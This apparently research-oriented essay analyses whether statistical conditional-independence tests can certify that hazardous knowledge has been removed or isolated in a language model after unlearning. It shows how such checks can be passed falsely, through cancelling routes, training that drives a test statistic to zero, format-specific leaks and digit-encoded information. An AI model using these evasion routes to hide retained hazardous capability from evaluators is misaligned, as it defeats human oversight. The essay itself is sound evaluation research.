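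With M removed, the model is still right 75% of the time. When H and U agree, which happens half the time, Y has the same sign as H and the model is right. When they disagree, Y is zero and the model guesses, so it is right half the time. With c = 1, the intact network's output is 1.5(H + U), which always has the same sign as 0.5(H + U), so its accuracy is also 75%. Removing M therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the network passed the statistical test perfectly.

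The partial covariance is zero because the contributions of two open paths cancel. With M fixed, the leak through R contributes +0.25. But fixing M also opens the path H → M ← U → R → Y, which produced the earlier false alarm and contributes −0.25.

The matching proportions of H and U in M and R would be less of a coincidence if an earlier layer had already mixed H and U into one signal that feeds both M and R. R would then be a scaled-down copy of M. The masking also requires M to have no variation of its own. If M contains private noise with variance 1, the partial covariance rises from 0 to 0.17 and the test detects the leak. An exact copy is a case of determinism, where one variable completely fixes another. This is much more common inside a network than in the populations that statisticians usually study.

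### How rare are these failures?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact failures almost never happen. If R₁ and R₂ carry H with weights b₁ and b₂ and affect the output with weights d₁ and d₂, their routes cancel only when b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ = 0. The solutions form a surface in the four-dimensional space of possible weights. A surface has no volume, just as a line has no area, so the set of solutions has measure zero, and weights drawn at random have zero probability of falling in it.

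Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this in 1993 for linear networks with Gaussian noise. Meek proved it for variables with finitely many values in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995). Boeken, Forré and Mooij extended the defence to distributions of any form in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024). The space of all such distributions is too large to have a standard measure of volume, so their most general result is about closeness instead. Every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful distribution has a neighbourhood that contains only faithful ones.

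This argument deals with exact failures if the weights are like random draws. Zhang and Spirtes note that it will not satisfy people who worry about the worst case, including most people in security. It also assumes that nothing about the system makes the weights more likely to fall on the surface where routes cancel, and that assumption needs to be justified for a trained network.

Near failures of faithfulness also cause trouble. If the first coin comes up heads 51% of the time, the bell is no longer independent of the second coin, but its probability of ringing differs by only 1.2 percentage points between heads and tails. Zhang and Spirtes therefore introduced a stronger assumption in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph, for some threshold λ between 0 and 1, if the partial correlation between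 two variables is larger than λ in absolute value whenever a path between them is open. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary faithfulness.

Near failures do take up volume, and Uhler and colleagues estimated how much. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each combination of size and density, and drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. For graphs with ten variables, each directly linked to two others on average, the following shares violated strong faithfulness.

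| Threshold λ | Share of parameter settings in violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | about 0.9 |
| 0.001 | about 0.7 |

In these figures, a network counts as a violation if even one of its partial correlations is too small. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 ways to choose which of the other eight variables to fix, so there are 11,520 partial correlations. The figures are alarming for anyone who wants to recover a whole graph from data, but they don't mean that a particular test misses a leak nine times in ten.

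Suppose that R has two routes and that all four weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The total leak, b₁d₁ + b₂d₂, is smaller than 0.01 in about 2% of draws. In most of those draws, both routes are weak, so each carries little. Two routes that are each stronger than about 0.1 cancel to within 0.01 in a little under 1% of draws. With random weights, a test that can detect a leak of 0.01 would therefore seldom miss a serious leak through two routes.

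Strong faithfulness is also a stronger assumption than a developer needs, because it rules out weak links, and a weak leak is mostly harmless. The 2003 paper by Zhang and Spirtes describes an alternative, the k-constraint, which requires each partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the size of the direct link between them. This allows weak links with small correlations but rules out a strong link that leaves almost no correlation. It is closer to the assumption behind an isolation test, although the leak in such a test usually runs through many links.

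### Why parallel paths make it worse

In a tree, only one path joins any two variables. Their covariance is the product of the weights along that path, multiplied by a factor that is never below 1, so it is small only if one of the weights is small. With several paths, the covariance is a sum whose terms can have opposite signs, so it can be close to zero even if every weight is large.

Uhler and colleagues tested this by requiring every weight to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This made violations much rarer in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs where many paths run side by side.

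Those graphs look much like the present problem. They have one variable at the start, one at the end and all the others in between, as if H reached Y through a row of separate components. For ten variables, which means eight parallel routes, the formulas that Uhler and colleagues derive give these lower limits on the share of weights in violation:

| Threshold λ | Tree | Eight parallel routes |
|---|---|---|
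| 0.01 | 8.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 64% |

R may contain thousands of routes. Suppose their weights are random, and each route's strength is the product of two weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The average size of a route is then 1/4, so 100 routes have a combined size of about 25. But about half are negative and cancel much of the rest, so the total a researcher would measure is typically only about 3.3. With 10,000 routes, the figures are 2,500 and 33. The researcher would still find a leak, but its measured size would greatly understate what the network could do if further training made the negative routes positive.

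### What knowing the order buys

These results assume that nobody knows which variables come first. The formula behind the 99.9% figure counts 1,032 ways the weights can come too close to a failure, and 1,016 of these arise from tests that hold the last variable fixed. In each of the other 16, one of the graph's 16 weights is close to zero. In a network, the last variable would be the model's answer. A researcher who knows that the answer comes last has no reason to hold it fixed when looking for links among earlier variables.

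If the order of the variables is known, a researcher can test each variable's link to one earlier variable at a time while holding all the other earlier variables fixed. In a linear network, this means regressing each variable on all the earlier ones, and each coefficient estimates one weight. Because each test measures a single direct link and not the sum of several routes, the effects of different routes can't cancel out.

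For the network with routes of +0.2 and −0.2, the regressions would give a weight of 1 from H to each of R₁ and R₂, 0.2 from R₁ to Y, and −0.2 from R₂ to Y. The researcher can multiply the weights along each route and see both leaks. The procedure also works for exclusive-or if the test can detect any form of dependence, not just linear dependence, because the bell depends on the first coin when the second is fixed.

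All this requires only that the true graph contain no arrows that could be deleted without violating the Markov condition, which is a much weaker assumption than faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes call this assumption minimality and say that it generally helps little without strong background knowledge about the causal order. A neural network's architecture provides that knowledge, at least between layers.

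But link-by-link testing needs more measurements than the original test, which needed only H, M and Y. The researcher must record every component of R that might carry a route, and anything outside the network that affects several components at once. Each component must also vary while the others stay fixed. The shared-cause example fails this last condition because R's contribution is exactly half of M. No two questions have the same M but a different R, so no regression can separate the two.

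Grouping neurons into larger components reduces the number of tests but can produce false alarms. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a story by McDermott in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects how he presses the detonator, and pressing it causes the explosion, but the building would have blown up without the bite. In the same way, H may change some neurons in a module while the output reads only others. H then affects the module and the module affects the output, but H does not affect the output through that module. Recording single neurons would resolve this, but it would require many more tests and the larger samples they need.

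### Does training favour cancellation?

The measure-zero defence relies on weights being random draws, but developers obtain them by training. Training could make cancellation more or less likely, depending on what it rewards. The following points about neural networks are based on argument rather than measurement.

Ordinary training on hazardous text should make cancellation less likely. It rewards correct answers, which means increasing the total contribution of all the routes. Training should therefore weaken or reverse any route that works against the others.

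Training a model not to reveal an answer, however, can produce cancellation without any coincidence. Suppose a developer has deleted M and penalises any information about H that remains in the output. Let R₁ and R₂ each carry H with weight 1, so that the remaining leak is d₁ + d₂, and let the penalty be (d₁ + d₂)². Initially only R₁ leaks, with d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes d₁ and d₂ in proportion to their effects on the penalty. These effects are equal, so both weights fall by the same amount at every step. Training stops when their sum is zero, at d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = −0.2, which gives the cancelling network from the start of this section.

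Many developers use weight decay, which would work against this outcome by steadily shrinking the weights in both routes towards zero. Continued training on ordinary text should also gradually remove the two routes, because they add noise to the output without improving it. However, both effects take time, and unlearning is often a brief final step.

There is firm evidence that a system can reliably produce this kind of independence, but it comes from control systems. Kennaway simulated a simple controller that, like a thermostat, adjusts its output to hold one quantity steady against an outside disturbance. The output directly affects the quantity, yet their correlation was 0.002. The disturbance also directly affects the quantity, and their correlation was 0.043, within the range of chance. The output and the disturbance, which are connected only through the quantity, had a correlation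 of −0.999. Changing the settings did not remove the pattern, because it results from the controller holding the quantity steady.

A penalty on hazardous answers acts like a thermostat during training, pushing the answers' dependence on H towards zero whenever it appears. If a developer trains directly against a particular statistic, a value of zero afterwards is weak evidence that the routes are gone, because the training was meant to produce that value. A thermostat keeps correcting for new disturbances, but the penalty stops acting when training ends, so nothing restores the balance in a released model after a user's fine-tuning shifts one of the weights.

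## What changes when the variables are a network's own activations?

In the linear network, M, R and Y each had their own noise term. A language model's activations have none, because its weights are fixed and every activation is a function of the weights and the prompt. The model computes the same activations each time it receives the same prompt, so all the variation in the recordings comes from differences between the questions.

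*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally describes a network as one input variable, a set of hidden variables, a function that computes each hidden variable, and an order of computation. Structure learning usually starts from a different kind of model. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that research on linear causal models almost always gives each variable its own source of randomness. This assumption rules out any variable that is an exact function of the others, as every activation is.

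### Independences that the graph does not imply

Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, explain the problem with a chain of three variables in which the first fixes the second exactly. If the first is the prompt, P, the chain is P → M → Y with M = f(P). Suppose that the model picks its answer partly at random, so that M influences Y without fixing it. Two independences then hold:

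- P ⟂ Y | M. The graph implies this one, because M lies between P and Y.
- M ⟂ Y | P. The graph does not imply this one, because an arrow joins M to Y. It holds because M is constant once the prompt is known, and a constant cannot covary with anything.

The PC algorithm removes the link between two variables whenever it finds them independent given others. Here it correctly removes the link between P and Y, but it also removes the one between M and Y. In the resulting graph, the output Y has no links, even though M and P both predict it.

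The rules for open and blocked paths in the last section are known as d-separation. The classical repair, from 1990, is D-separation (with a capital D), which also counts a variable as fixed if the variables the researcher holds fixed determine it. In the chain, fixing P also fixes M, which explains the extra independence.

Yang and colleagues write that it was unclear whether D-separation finds every independence that determinism creates. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues argue in *Factored Space Models* (2024) that it does not. Their example is a list of numbers, the mean of the list, and a third variable equal to the mean plus noise. This is the same chain as before, but Günther and colleagues cite D-separation as the criterion for such cases. The two papers probably differ over whether the rule applies to the ends of a path as well as the variables in between.

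A clearer failure, and one that matters more for networks, is that D-separation follows determination only from causes to effects, although an effect can also determine its cause. Suppose that the prompt P feeds both M and R, both feed the output, and M takes a different value for every prompt. Then fixing M fixes P, and with it R. The graph doesn't record that M is different for every prompt, so D-separation treats the path through P and R as open even though nothing on it can vary.

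Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space model, which starts from a set of independent factors, such as a series of coin flips, and treats every variable as a function of them. The history of a variable, given what is already known, is roughly the smallest set of factors needed to work it out. What we know can link factors. For example, if we know that two coins match, the history of the first coin includes both. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if their histories share no factor, whatever value the third takes. In the chain, once P is known, no factors are needed to work out M, so its history is empty and it is independent of Y. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that structural independence holds exactly when two variables are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent.

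This gives a correct account of the independences, but it doesn't distinguish M from R. To apply it to a test of hazardous knowledge, someone would have to describe the questions as combinations of independent factors, such as topic, length and the position of the right answer. M and R would both be functions of those factors, because neither has factors of its own.

### A part that only copies the prompt

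In a hypothetical network, M stores an exact copy of the prompt and contains no virology knowledge. R receives the prompt through a separate connection, retrieves the answer, and passes it to the output. The model is right 90% of the time on the two-option test.

M's value identifies the question. Each question has one correct answer, and the model always responds to it in the same way, so H and Y are both constant once M is known, and Y ⟂ H | M holds. But all the knowledge is in R, so the model is still right 90% of the time after M is deleted. A researcher who relied on the independence would wrongly conclude that M is the only route from H to Y.

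Measuring the dependence between M and H would be just as misleading. M determines H completely, since someone who knew virology could read the question off M and answer it, but that person would be supplying the knowledge.

Real activations come close to this. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer with random starting weights, the final activation vector at the last token is different for every prompt with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same last-token vector in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

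*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the theorem treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even in heavily rounded models. A more serious limit is that the theorem covers the whole activation vector at a token, while a designated part may be a few neurons that discard most of the prompt. But the statistical test only requires M to differ between the questions used, not to identify every possible prompt, and even one neuron with a continuous range of values will normally differ across WMDP's biology questions.

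### Two identical copies

Now suppose that M and R both retrieve the answer, always agree (M = R), and are right 90% of the time. The network could compute its output from M, R, or both, and the recordings would be the same in all three cases.

| The output reads | Y ⟂ H given M | Y ⟂ H given R | Accuracy with M deleted | Accuracy with R deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M only | holds | holds | 50% | 90% |
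| R only | holds | holds | 90% | 50% |
| M and R equally | holds | holds | 90% | 90% |

A researcher would attribute the whole capability to whichever of M and R they held fixed, and could distinguish the cases only by deletion.

This is a failure of the intersection property, which states that if A is independent of B given C, and of C given B, then A is independent of B and C jointly. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, shows that the property fails whenever A varies and can be computed both from B alone and from C alone. Here the output can be computed from M alone and from R alone. The property holds if every combination of values has some chance of occurring, but when M and R are identical copies they always have the same value, so most combinations are impossible.

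The copies needn't be exact. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which one variable lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. A second variable equals the first plus noise of at most 0.3, so it always has the same sign. An outcome depends only on that sign, plus some noise. Given either variable, the outcome is independent of the other, and the data cannot show which one the outcome depends on. Peters proves that the problem disappears if every noise term ranges over an unbroken interval. Activations could easily have a gap like the one between −1 and 1 in this example, if one answer produces clearly positive values and the other clearly negative ones.

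Repeating the test with R held fixed instead of M is an easy safeguard. If R contains no information about the answer, Y should still depend on H in this second test. If Y is independent of H again, the pass for M is not evidence of isolation. With whole activation vectors, almost every network will give this result, isolated or not, because R normally also identifies the prompt.

### Knowing the order no longer helps

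The remedy for cancelling routes was to test each link with all other earlier variables held fixed, but this requires variables that can vary separately. In a network, one layer's activations determine the next layer's, so a researcher who holds a whole layer fixed will see no variation in the next. Holding all but one of the layer's neurons fixed usually determines the last one too, because the others identify the prompt. A bigger test set doesn't help, because each new prompt changes every activation at once.

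This remedy also offers less here than in biology or economics, where researchers run the regressions to estimate unknown weights. A developer already has the network's weights, which show that R connects to the output but not whether the signal on that connection includes answers to virology questions.

### Ways to restore the missing variation

The most direct way is to add random noise to the activations while the network runs. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper on measuring how much layers retain about their inputs, requires the noise to be part of the network's operation, so that it passes on to later layers. It contrasts this with earlier work that only rounded the recorded activations into bins.

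The duplicate network shows the reason for this requirement. Let M and R both equal H, and let Y = cM + dR with c + d = 1. The table gives the partial covariance of H and Y with M fixed.

| Noise | Output reads M only | Output reads both equally | Output reads R only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the network, variance 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| In the network, variance 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
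| In the recordings only, variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noise inside the network makes M and R differ on some questions, and the output then matches whichever of the two it is computed from. Noise in the recordings produces the same false alarm in all three networks.

But the noise has to be large. At a variance of 0.01, a network that takes all its answers from R yields a partial covariance of only 0.01. If later layers respond only to an activation's sign, as in Peters's example, small noise makes no difference. Large noise makes the network perform worse, and the test then examines a noisy version of the model. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports evidence that noisy networks are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary ones, but that evidence comes from tracking information about inputs, which is a different purpose. Adding noise to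 R and watching the output is also an experiment on the network, so the statistical test loses its main advantage, which is that it needs only recordings.

Another option is to vary the prompts more by paraphrasing questions, changing their format and shuffling the answer choices. This can separate features that always occurred together in the original test. Suppose M responds to a question's wording and R to its format. If the test has only one format, R never varies because of format. Even with more varied prompts, every activation is still a function of the prompt, so M can still be enough to identify the question. The result also applies to a different set of prompts from the original test. Randomly generated text would be useless for this purpose because it has no right answers.

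A model can sample its answer in proportion to the options' probabilities instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. This adds randomness at the end, to Y but not to M or R, so neither the copied prompt nor the duplicate becomes easier to detect. If the model samples a written chain of reasoning before it answers, M and R will vary between runs on the same question. However, both are still functions of the text so far, and causes no longer run one way from H to M to Y.

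The last option is to use coarser variables, for example by replacing M's thousands of activations with one summary number. Many questions will then share a summary value, and H can vary among them. Most researchers would do this anyway, since no two questions have identical activations. However, the test then concerns the summary rather than M. Whatever the summary leaves out can still reach the output through M, and it will look like a leak through R.

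### Topic and answers

A summary of a component can also capture the wrong information. The easiest signal to find in a language model's activations is often the text's topic, and a network can represent a topic without being able to answer any questions about it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text with medical content filtered out. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria. They then trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on a model trained on unfiltered text, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

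Their explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. This fits their other finding that probes on the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Both subjects were unfamiliar to those models, so a general signal of unfamiliarity would not distinguish them.

Filtered models like these are the reference models for isolation, so a topic signal in R cannot count as a failure. A developer may even want one. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, and those with medical tokens removed outright from the training data refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests.

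A dependence test can mislead when its questions mix subjects. Suppose that half the questions are on school biology, where a model is right 85% of the time, and half are on virology, where it guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. If the topic is coded as +1 for school biology and −1 for virology, and each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, their covariance is 0.3. Any neuron in R that tracks the topic will therefore help to predict whether the model is right, even if no part of the network contains any knowledge of virology. The same thing happens if Y is the model's score for the correct option.

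Testing only within virology removes this effect. Using H, the position of the correct answer, and the option the model picks as the two variables also removes it, as long as shuffling has made H unrelated to the topic. The topic can still help a little with the answers, for instance when one option plainly belongs to another subject. A reference model also gets this help, so comparing the model with one accounts for it.

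### Which variables to record

Researchers who study how networks compute their answers often look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuits they find depend on how they define the network's components and connections. Whether hazardous knowledge counts as isolated also depends on those definitions.

Two neurons might equal H + T and H − T, where T is the topic and is unrelated to H. If M is the first neuron and R the second, both carry the answer. But their sum carries only H, and their difference only T. If we describe the network by these two directions in activation space, the answer is in only one of them. Both descriptions reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the general point that such changes of description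 are always available. A claim of isolation therefore has to refer to the units the developer would delete. If those units are experts, confining the knowledge to a single direction doesn't help when that direction is spread across all of them.

After establishing what M and R consist of, a researcher has to decide whether to treat each as many variables or as one. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) compare these options in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*. Climate scientists face the same choice when they ask whether sea temperatures across the Pacific affect air pressure over the Atlantic, because each is measured at many locations.

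Testing components one at a time can miss a leak. In one of Ninad and colleagues' examples, a vector has two components, one an exact function of the other, and both affect an outcome. If each component determines the other, neither adds information about the outcome once the other is known, so the PC algorithm removes both links and finds no connection. The same would happen with two neurons in R that determine each other. Testing R as a whole vector is safer, because the two neurons together still predict the outcome.

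For M it is the worse one. M is the variable held fixed, and holding a whole vector fixed brings back the copied-prompt problem. But a summary of M can go wrong in both directions. Ninad and colleagues warn against keeping only the first principal component, the direction in which a vector varies most, because the causal link may run through a different one. Sums and averages can also create dependence. Let M consist of two neurons,

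m₁ = H + noise

m₂ = noise

Y = m₁ + 2m₂

where H and the noise terms have variance 1, and there is no route through R. With both neurons fixed, the partial covariance of H and Y is zero, as it should be. With only their sum fixed, it is −0.33. The output gives m₂ twice the weight of m₁, and the sum doesn't, so some of M's influence remains and looks like a leak.

A better summary of M would be how much it adds directly to each option's score, which a researcher could calculate from the output's weights and hold fixed. In the copied-prompt network, these amounts would be unrelated to the answer, so Y would still depend on H and the network would correctly fail the test. The duplicate network would still pass, because M's contribution matches R's on every question. If M also feeds later layers of R, the direct amounts would miss M's effect on the output through those layers, so even a perfectly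 isolated network could fail.

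## Can a finite sample confirm conditional independence?

Suppose a researcher has a summary of M that avoids these problems, so the partial correlation between H and Y is zero if the network is isolated and nonzero if it leaks. (Partial correlation is partial covariance on a scale from −1 to 1.) The researcher can still only estimate this correlation from recordings on a limited number of questions, and the estimate will almost never be exactly zero, even if the network is isolated. The number of questions needed depends on whether the developer has to prove isolation or a critic has to prove a leak.

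### Absence of evidence

Most tests of independence start with the null hypothesis that independence holds. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much dependence as the data contain if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of dependence. A higher value means only that the data are compatible with independence, and they may be equally compatible with a leak. Almost any network will get a high p-value on a test with five questions, so a developer who offers a high p-value as proof of isolation benefits from asking fewer questions.

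Unlearning researchers often use p-values this way. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught models facts about 200 fictitious authors and then tried to remove the facts about 2, 10 or 20 of them. For each of the 20 questions about an author, they calculated the ratio of the model's probability for wrong answers to its probability for the right one. They then tested whether these ratios had the same distribution as in a reference model. They called the p-value "forget quality" and took a high value as a sign of "strong forgetting".

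Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With two authors (40 questions), this gap can reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors (400 questions), the limit is about 10 points. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large. In *Nullify* (2026), for example, the centre of the treated model's distribution was 0.04 below the reference model's on both the 10-author and the 20-author set, but forget quality was 0.96 on the first and 0.58 on the second. The 0.96 is not stronger evidence of a match than the 0.58, because when two samples come from the same distribution, all p-values are about equally likely.

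A very sensitive test can instead reject a model over differences unrelated to the forgotten data. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports a test that distinguished a reference model from other models retrained without the forgotten images, because those models had used a different batch size or half as many training steps. Retraining without the data removes it as completely as possible, so a test for exact equality will eventually fail every model.

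### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest dependence that would be harmless, and the null hypothesis is that the true dependence is at least that large. The developer succeeds only if the data rule this out, so a small sample makes success harder. Drug trials use such tests to show that a new treatment works about as well as an old one. According to the medical tutorial *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials*, the simplest method is to calculate a confidence interval, which can then be compared with the margin. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) proposes a similar reversal for structure learning, in which an algorithm removes a link only after showing that the dependence is small.

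The number of prompts follows from an approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. He transformed a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which is almost equal to r when r is small. With n independent prompts and k variables held fixed, z is roughly normally distributed, with a standard error of 1/√(n − k − 3). If the researcher holds one summary of M fixed, k is 1, and for large n the standard error is about 1/√n.

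A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. A half-width of 0.01 therefore requires a sample size n of (1.96/0.01)², or about 38,400.

An equivalence test needs more prompts. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, which check that the partial correlation is below the margin and above minus the margin. Both succeed if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. In a perfectly isolated network, the estimate falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. With a margin of 0.01, n is (2.927/0.01)², or about 86,000. With 38,400 prompts, an isolated network would pass about a quarter of the time.

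| Goal | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval with this half-width | 380 | 38,400 | 3.8 million |
| Equivalence test with this margin, true value zero | 860 | 86,000 | 8.6 million |
| Equivalence test with this margin, true value half the margin | 2,500 | 247,000 | 25 million |

WMDP's 1,273 biology questions give a 95% interval with a half-width of 0.055, and the smallest margin that an isolated network would meet 80% of the time is 0.082. Holding neurons fixed individually increases both figures, because each fixed neuron reduces n − k − 3 by one, where n is the number of questions and k is the number of fixed neurons. With 1,000 neurons fixed, 1,273 questions give about as much precision as 270 would with none fixed, and with 1,273 or more neurons fixed the calculation is impossible.

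Typical unlearning experiments are much smaller because they aim to show a large change. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, pools 600 observations per comparison, giving it more than a 95% chance of detecting a 30% relative fall in leakage. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) instead runs equivalence tests, with a margin of five percentage points, and notes that nobody seems to have used them for such claims in unlearning before. One of its experiments used ten image classes, but the noisier of two measures would have required about 40 for a conclusive result.

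Whoever runs the test should set the margin before seeing the data, since any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. On a two-option test, a correlation of 0.082 between the answers and the answer key means 54% right instead of 50%, so a margin of 0.082 is stricter than it may look. Few people would worry if the model were slightly better than chance on every question, but the same average could come from a model that guesses on most questions and knows the answers to the rest.

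### One prompt in a thousand

Take a network that has lost M. On 999 prompts out of 1,000 it guesses between two options, and on the remaining one R supplies the right answer. The prompts that work might share an unusual format or contain a certain phrase. With both variables coded −1 and +1, the correlation between H and Y is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The model's accuracy is 50.05%, but a user who discovers the format can get the right answer to any question by putting it in that format.

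An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 and 86,000 prompts would pass this network 78% of the time, compared with 80% for a network without the hazardous knowledge. An ordinary test would need about 7.8 million prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak. With 1,273 random prompts, there is a 28% chance that none has the format that reveals the leak. Someone who suspected that format could detect the leak with ten prompts, because a guesser would get all ten two-option questions right only once in 1,024 attempts.

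Nguyen, Duong and Nguyen (2026), in *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution*, describe a general problem in detecting dependence that exists only in a small region. A statistic averaged over all the data dilutes the dependence, while a statistic restricted to a narrow region has too few observations. They say averaging also dilutes dependence that appears only among a variable's highest values, such as the top tenth.

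### What the test questions must contain

Adversaries do not choose prompts at random, so the test should include the kinds of prompt they would try: other formats and languages, paraphrases, known jailbreaks, and long conversations that approach the subject indirectly. It also needs enough questions on each hazardous subtopic to give a separate result for each, because a result for the whole test set can hide what happens in part of it. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) calls this problem subgroup masking. Its early experiments show that standard checks can miss remaining influence because of subgroup masking or cancellation.

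Testing each group separately also saves prompts. Suppose prompts fall into 50 equally common groups and the margin is 0.1 within each. About 2,000 prompts per group, or 100,000 in all, give an isolated network an 80% chance of passing all 50 tests. A leak of 0.1 in one group adds only 0.002 to the overall correlation, and a single pooled test would need about 2.1 million prompts to rule that out. However, someone has to think of the groups before testing.

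The calculations also require independent prompts. Rewriting each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions 30 ways would produce 38,190 prompts, but a model that answers one version correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. If success on any two versions of a question has a correlation of 0.5, those prompts provide about as much information as 2,460 independent ones. Rewording helps to find a format that works, but it cannot replace questions about different facts.

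It is also worth checking that the test can detect a leak. *Compared to What?* (2026) checks unlearning diagnostics on three models: one that learned the facts, one that never learned them, and one that learned them but suppresses them. The suppressed model has exactly the same activations as the first up to a certain layer, so it still contains the facts. A diagnostic that can't distinguish it from the model that never learned them cannot certify removal. The most consistent sign of a treated model was that it gave the right answer far less probability than a model that had never learned it, so a comparison with a reference model should look for scores that are too low as well as too high.

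### A theorem about valid tests

The calculations so far assume that H and Y depend linearly on M. Without some assumption of this kind, no number of prompts is enough to confirm conditional independence, as Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. A test is valid here if it gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which Y ⟂ H | M holds. If M is continuous, a valid test also detects dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence and however large the sample, so it does no better than raising an alarm at random one time in 20.

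The proof starts with any network that has a leak and writes the value of H into digits of M far beyond the decimal point. This barely changes M, but M now determines H, so H adds no information about Y once M is known, and Y ⟂ H | M holds. The recordings look almost the same as before, so the test reports a leak almost as often. If it detected the original leak more than 5% of the time, it would therefore give false alarms more than 5% of the time in the altered network, and would not be valid. A test could be designed to check exactly those digits, but Shah and Peters show that there are so many ways to encode H in M that, for any given test, at least one defeats it.

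A similar construction shows the reverse problem, which faces a developer who wants to confirm independence. Let H be a fair coin flip with values 1 and −1, and let Y equal H when the thirtieth decimal of M is even and −H when it is odd. Once M is known, H determines Y. But H, Y and M look unrelated to anyone who doesn't check that decimal. An equivalence test that usually passes a network whose Y is random will pass this one just as often. Training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but ruling it out requires an assumption about networks that no sample can provide.

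### What the theorem leaves open

Language models commonly use half-precision numbers, which keep two or three significant digits, so strictly speaking every activation is discrete. The theorem does not apply to discrete variables, because a researcher can group the questions by the value of M and run an ordinary test of independence in each group. But this requires multiple questions with the same value of M, and a vector of thousands of activations almost never repeats.

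Rounding a summary of M more coarsely produces groups, but M still varies within each one. In the linear network with a = c = 1 and no leak, splitting the questions into two equal groups by their value of M leaves an average within-group covariance of 0.36 between H and Y. With ten equal groups it is 0.04, still four times a margin of 0.01.

The theorem also does not apply if the researcher knows the distribution of H given M. The researcher can then draw many artificial answer keys from that distribution and see how much dependence on Y arises by chance. A researcher who shuffles the options knows the overall distribution of H, but not its distribution given M, which depends on how much virology M has learned.

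A third option is to assume that the distribution of H and Y changes slowly as M changes, so that questions with similar values of M are comparable. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) lists several tests valid under versions of this assumption. But the assumption has to limit how fast the distribution changes, and a network that switches sharply at some threshold may exceed that limit.

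Sutherland also examines a weaker kind of validity, which requires only that a test's false-alarm rate eventually settle at 5%, after a number of observations that may differ for each distribution. Most practical tests claim no more than this. Sutherland proves that no such test can eventually detect every dependence. For any such test, there are dependent distributions for which the detection rate stays barely above 5%, however many observations are collected. Two earlier papers had claimed otherwise, but their proofs contained errors.

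Sutherland's positive result is closer to what a developer needs. Given enough questions, a test with this weaker validity can detect every dependence above a chosen threshold. The test estimates the dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, then raises an alarm with a probability that increases linearly from 5% at zero to 100% at the threshold. A network halfway to the threshold would trigger the alarm 52.5% of the time. But without further assumptions, no one can say in advance how many questions are enough.

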